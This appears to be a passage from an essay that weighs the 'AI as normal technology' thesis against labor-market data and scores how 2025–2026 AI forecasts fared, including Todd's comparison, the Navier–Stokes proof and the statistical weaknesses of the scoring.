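None of this requires AI to stall. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep increasing and say that their argument applies even if progress in methods speeds up without limit. A reader of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, quotes a section heading in which they say that anyone who came to agree with them because of GPT-5 may have misunderstood the thesis. Only evidence about how AI is used can refute the thesis, so the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't refute it.

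Software is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They call the adoption of AI in software engineering exceptionally rapid, and the profession has few regulatory barriers. Slow diffusion may still describe hospitals or courts, but it can't explain why engineers keep their jobs at companies that already use agents every day. To explain that, Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on the sandwich argument. Slow diffusion also does little to delay the automated coder, since the milestone is met once a single AI company depends on AI to that extent, and AI companies adopt their own tools first.

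### Critics of the normal technology view

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually but says it does not follow that AI is normal. The blogger thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035, and disagrees with them mostly about how deeply AI could eventually change human life.

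*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises another objection to the label. In an interview, Narayanan described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. The post argues that a system that capable would need human-like generalization and could hardly count as normal. Anthropic's Jack Clark argues that if AI advances as much as he expects, nobody will be able to treat it as a normal technology.

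The critics have a point. Electricity never helped to invent better electricity, whereas a technology that speeds up its own development could also help companies reorganize, for example by reading old emails that contain undocumented knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an AI still can't accept legal responsibility for a refund or make two departments agree. How much of the delay AI itself could remove is an open question that the historical examples don't settle.

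### Evidence from pay and employment

The best data on what happened after adoption come from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses surveys from late 2023 and late 2024 of workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect early, including software developers, accountants and teachers. Each survey went to 115,000 people, and the second received 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and occupations through December 2024.

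The two economists compared how pay and hours changed for people who used chatbots and for similar people who didn't. The estimated effects centered on zero for both, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%. FlowingData (2025) reports that an earlier version of the study had ruled out effects above 1%. The results were no different for daily users, and none of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect.

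Chatbots did change how people worked. In the earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the average time saved at about 3%, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided their own and trained people to use them, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent the saved time on other parts of their job. About 17% of users in workplaces with active AI programs had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced.

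Young workers in these occupations were losing ground in Denmark, as in the United States. But workplaces that adopted chatbots did not reduce their early-career employment more than other workplaces did, which suggests that adoption wasn't the cause. The comparison can't detect an effect that is the same for adopters and non-adopters, as might happen if firms everywhere hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to improve.

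The study tracks pay and hours, which don't measure productivity directly, since a person can produce more and earn the same. People often cite it anyway as evidence that AI does little for productivity. Its data show how slowly chatbots affected the labor market in their first two years, but they end a year before the improvement in coding agents that changed Karpathy's mind. The effects of today's agents could be larger or faster.

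More recent American figures also show little sign of mass replacement of workers. In 2025 New York began asking companies that announce large layoffs whether AI was a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor report that by late May 2026 only one company had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Public announcements suggest a larger role for AI, but 59% of hiring managers in one survey admitted that they emphasized AI when explaining cuts because it sounded better than financial trouble. In a separate survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had done so because of AI they had put to use.

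Layoffs may not capture AI's effect on jobs, because companies can shrink by not replacing people who leave. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI. If employment would otherwise have grown by 5% a year, growth of 2% would leave about 13% fewer jobs after five years than there would have been, even though the total had risen. The estimate leaves out self-employed engineers, so part of the slowdown may reflect people starting their own businesses.

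## How the forecasts have fared so far

Some forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be compared with events. The writer Benjamin Todd did this for 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He concluded that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, contrary to the usual complaint about hype.

### Todd's comparison

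In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and gave rough figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. He counts about three of those figures as on track and three or four as too low. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, so he could compare his later forecasts with those of the rest of the panel.

| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
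| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Well below Todd on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $225 billion for leading AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |

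FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard math problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. Todd had not expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. Their predictions for the next six months would have done well as predictions for the next six to 18 months. Even the AI 2027 scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company bringing in $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was bringing in about $65 billion.

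The direction of these errors is clearer than the ranking of the groups. For example, LEAP's superforecasters expected a slightly longer time horizon at the end of 2026 than its experts did.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he had assumed that progress would slow partway back to its earlier trend. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

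This is easier to see in the odds of a correct answer, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a score of *p*. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 10% to 20%, but going from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only 1.2. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by 33. Another year at that rate would give a score of about 96%, close to what happened. But OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score to 24% in December 2024. Starting from there, the odds only doubled in 2025, and the same method predicts 58% for the end of 2026. A forecaster who understood the curve could therefore still be far off, depending on which starting score they used.

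### Mathematics

Almost nobody foresaw how quickly AI would solve famous open problems. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054, and at least this result of the survey is now public. Todd himself had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

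OpenAI published its solution to one of these problems on September 8, 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down. OpenAI's system proved that it can, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite in a finite time.

Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once, proposing ideas and running code, and reached a solution after 88 hours. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The flow they found is a shrinking vortex that spirals toward a center and speeds up while its total energy stays finite. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as two of the four official versions of the problem allow.

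A few people had expected something like this. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who made a forecast in July 2025 that Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". Demis Hassabis said in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. His timing was right to within a few months, although a rival company solved one first.

Navier–Stokes was also the most likely of the problems to be solved. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says that everyone agreed it would be next and that people were already close to a solution. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* reports that OpenAI tried all six open problems before concentrating on this one, and spent millions of dollars on computing. The result was therefore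 less surprising to specialists in fluids than to the AI researchers who had forecast 2054. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain this way.

The proof also shows that a forecast can correctly predict what AI will be able to do but misjudge how valuable the results will be. Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

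### Forecasts that came too early

The best-known miss is Dario Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI wrote an estimated 29% of US programmers' Python code in December 2024, so that share would have had to triple. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the prediction as missed, along with Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that AI would outperform radiologists within five years.

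By September 2026, the website had settled five forecasts, and only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. This record looks much worse for the optimists than Todd's results, but it is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because the website deliberately collects the loudest predictions and AI models check its verdicts.

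Company leaders have done worst on jobs. Reason's *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Amodei, who had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs, also began to describe its effects more mildly. Reason points out that both the evidence and commercial interests may have led them to change their message. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

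Outsiders underestimated revenue, but OpenAI was reportedly $20 billion below its own earlier projections in October 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Todd's forecast of $225 billion may also turn out too high. If it covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, their revenue would have to grow about 18% a month from July to December to reach it.

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in more detail in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), in which Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how long each development took in reality and in the story. The scenario had an AI company reaching a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, so progress on this measure was about a third as fast as in the story. The scenario also had AI scoring 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but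 the best score was 74.5%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. They averaged within each category of prediction first; averaging the individual predictions directly would have given 75%. The group's August estimate of 70% to 90% used newer data, but Lifland and colleagues had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. Some of the apparent improvement may come from no longer counting early misses. The group also acknowledged that China, unlike in the scenario, had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and that AI companies were less secure than predicted.

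Skeptics have also made bad predictions. Dan Luu examined those of Ed Zitron, one of the most widely cited skeptics, in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron had argued that the big technology companies were investing in AI because they were in decline. Meta's growth counts against that explanation, though it doesn't show that AI works.

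### How the wording changes the verdict

Amodei's forecast doesn't specify whose code AI would write or how to count it. By December 2025 the share was high for Andrej Karpathy and other early users of coding agents, but it may have been much lower at a bank maintaining old COBOL programs. The share also depends on whether one counts all the lines written or only those kept. Suppose an AI writes 900 lines, or 90% of the code, and an engineer writes the other 100. If the company keeps all the engineer's lines but only 44% of the AI's, the rate in the recorded sessions that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, the AI's share of the finished program is 396 out of 496 lines, or about 80%.

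The wording has an even larger effect on the mathematics forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems counts a problem as solved when the Clay Mathematics Institute does. The institute, which awards the prizes, requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years.

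Mayland gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. If the Clay institute follows its rules, his forecast will score almost perfectly, with a Brier penalty of 0.02² = 0.0004. Someone who correctly expected AI to find a proof in 2026, but gave 50% without reading the rules, will get a penalty of 0.25. Todd calls his 7% "woefully off", but it will also score well if he was answering the same question.

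The outcome for 2030 is still open. If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in early 2027, the two-year waiting period will end in early 2029. But the only earlier prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, came seven years after publication, and a similar delay would put the decision in 2034. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. Mayland, who gave 40%, thought the prize rules might explain why others gave lower forecasts, so forecasters may have doubted that the committee would act in time as much as they doubted AI's abilities.

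Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter in another way. The AI must solve the problem while "operating independently", and the proof must be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast, from just 17 forecasters, was December 2035. Whether the AI operated independently could be disputed here. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up an approach that he and Levent Alpöge had spent months developing, and OpenAI denies having had access to their work.

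### Who counts as everyone

Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI depends on whose forecasts he included. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered a survey around the end of 2024. Most had a few years of experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
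|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group was almost exactly right about FrontierMath, but too high on the programming benchmark and too low on revenue by nearly half. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had also been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. These errors contradict the common view that enthusiasts are right about test scores but exaggerate how useful AI is.

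An older tournament confirms that more cautious groups underestimated AI. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions on 172 questions about threats to humanity, and the outcomes of 38 are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to AI achievements that later happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
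|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on some other technologies. Both groups overestimated how cheap green hydrogen would become and how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, but the experts did so by more. Perhaps experts in a technology usually expect more of it than superforecasters do, which makes their forecasts better when progress is fast but worse when it is slow. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither was more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

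### Weaknesses in the scoring

Todd compares middle estimates with outcomes, which shows whether a forecast was too high or too low but not whether the forecaster was overconfident. He reports that three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated range and that the other two were much too low. If these were LEAP's usual interquartile ranges, two misses in five are normal, although the size of the misses still matters. He counted some forecasts as on track before their deadline at the end of 2026.

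Benchmark scores can make progress look more surprising than it is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a score of 14% for 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones.

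New problem sets appear regularly, and the official score is the best on any set, so it can overstate a model's ability. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem has a 16% chance of scoring at least 33% (five out of 15) on one set, but about a 50% chance (1 − 0.84⁴) of doing so at least once in four sets. The later score of 53% is too high to explain this way, so the experts were still wrong, but by less than the first result suggested.

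Most of the resolved questions also concern work with checkable answers, and Epoch AI warns that even a benchmark of AI research tasks is much tidier than real research. Todd's figures for revenue and AI-assisted work show that people use AI more than expected, but not how much of an engineer's job AI can do. None of his questions covered whether a company could manage without its engineers.

Nor are Todd's results independent of one another. Better models raise scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro at the same time, and they attract paying customers too. If *n* results have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry roughly as much information as

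*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Five results with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3. The 18 months Todd examined also included an unusually fast period. Anyone who had scored programming forecasts in mid-2025 would have found that the optimists were ahead of events.

### No score for formal methods experts

Nobody appears to have scored the forecasts of formal methods experts as a group. Few of them have published forecasts with dates and probabilities, and RAND's survey of 23 experts is only six months old. The closest thing to a track record is a secondhand report that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026, which it now does. Martin Kleppmann's December 2025 prediction that verification would become much cheaper also seems correct after the xv6 project, but his prediction of mainstream use remains untested. Geoffrey Irving's forecasts about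 compilers, Linux and chips are precise enough to score at the end of 2027.

### From 2026 to 2030

Epoch AI found that, among the 421 forecasters surveyed, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-term predictions as those who expected it later. People who expected it by 2030 had predicted higher benchmark scores, and those who expected it later had a slight, statistically insignificant advantage in accuracy. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no connection with how much risk people saw for humanity by 2100.

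People can make the same short-term forecast for different reasons. Suppose Nadia, Felix and Kurt were asked in 2025 whether AI would score above 90% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Nadia said there was a 60% chance because she thought AI was starting to speed up its own development. Felix also said 60%, but because he expected rapid gains wherever a computer can check the answer. Kurt expected a plateau and said 5%.

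Nadia and Felix each gave this result a 60% chance, and Kurt gave it 5%, so an observer who had trusted all three equally should now trust Nadia and Felix each 12 times as much as Kurt. The result gives no reason to prefer Nadia to Felix, although they disagree about 2030. Nadia predicts that AI will have replaced software engineers by then, while Felix predicts that companies will still need people to work out what customers want.

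Being right about 2026 should therefore make a forecast for 2030 only a little more credible, mostly compared with forecasts of an early plateau. Repeated errors in one direction are more useful, because forecasters can correct for them. Todd says his forecasts improved after he made such a correction at the end of 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Given their record on AI so far, both numbers are probably too low, but four underestimated test results aren't enough to estimate by how much.
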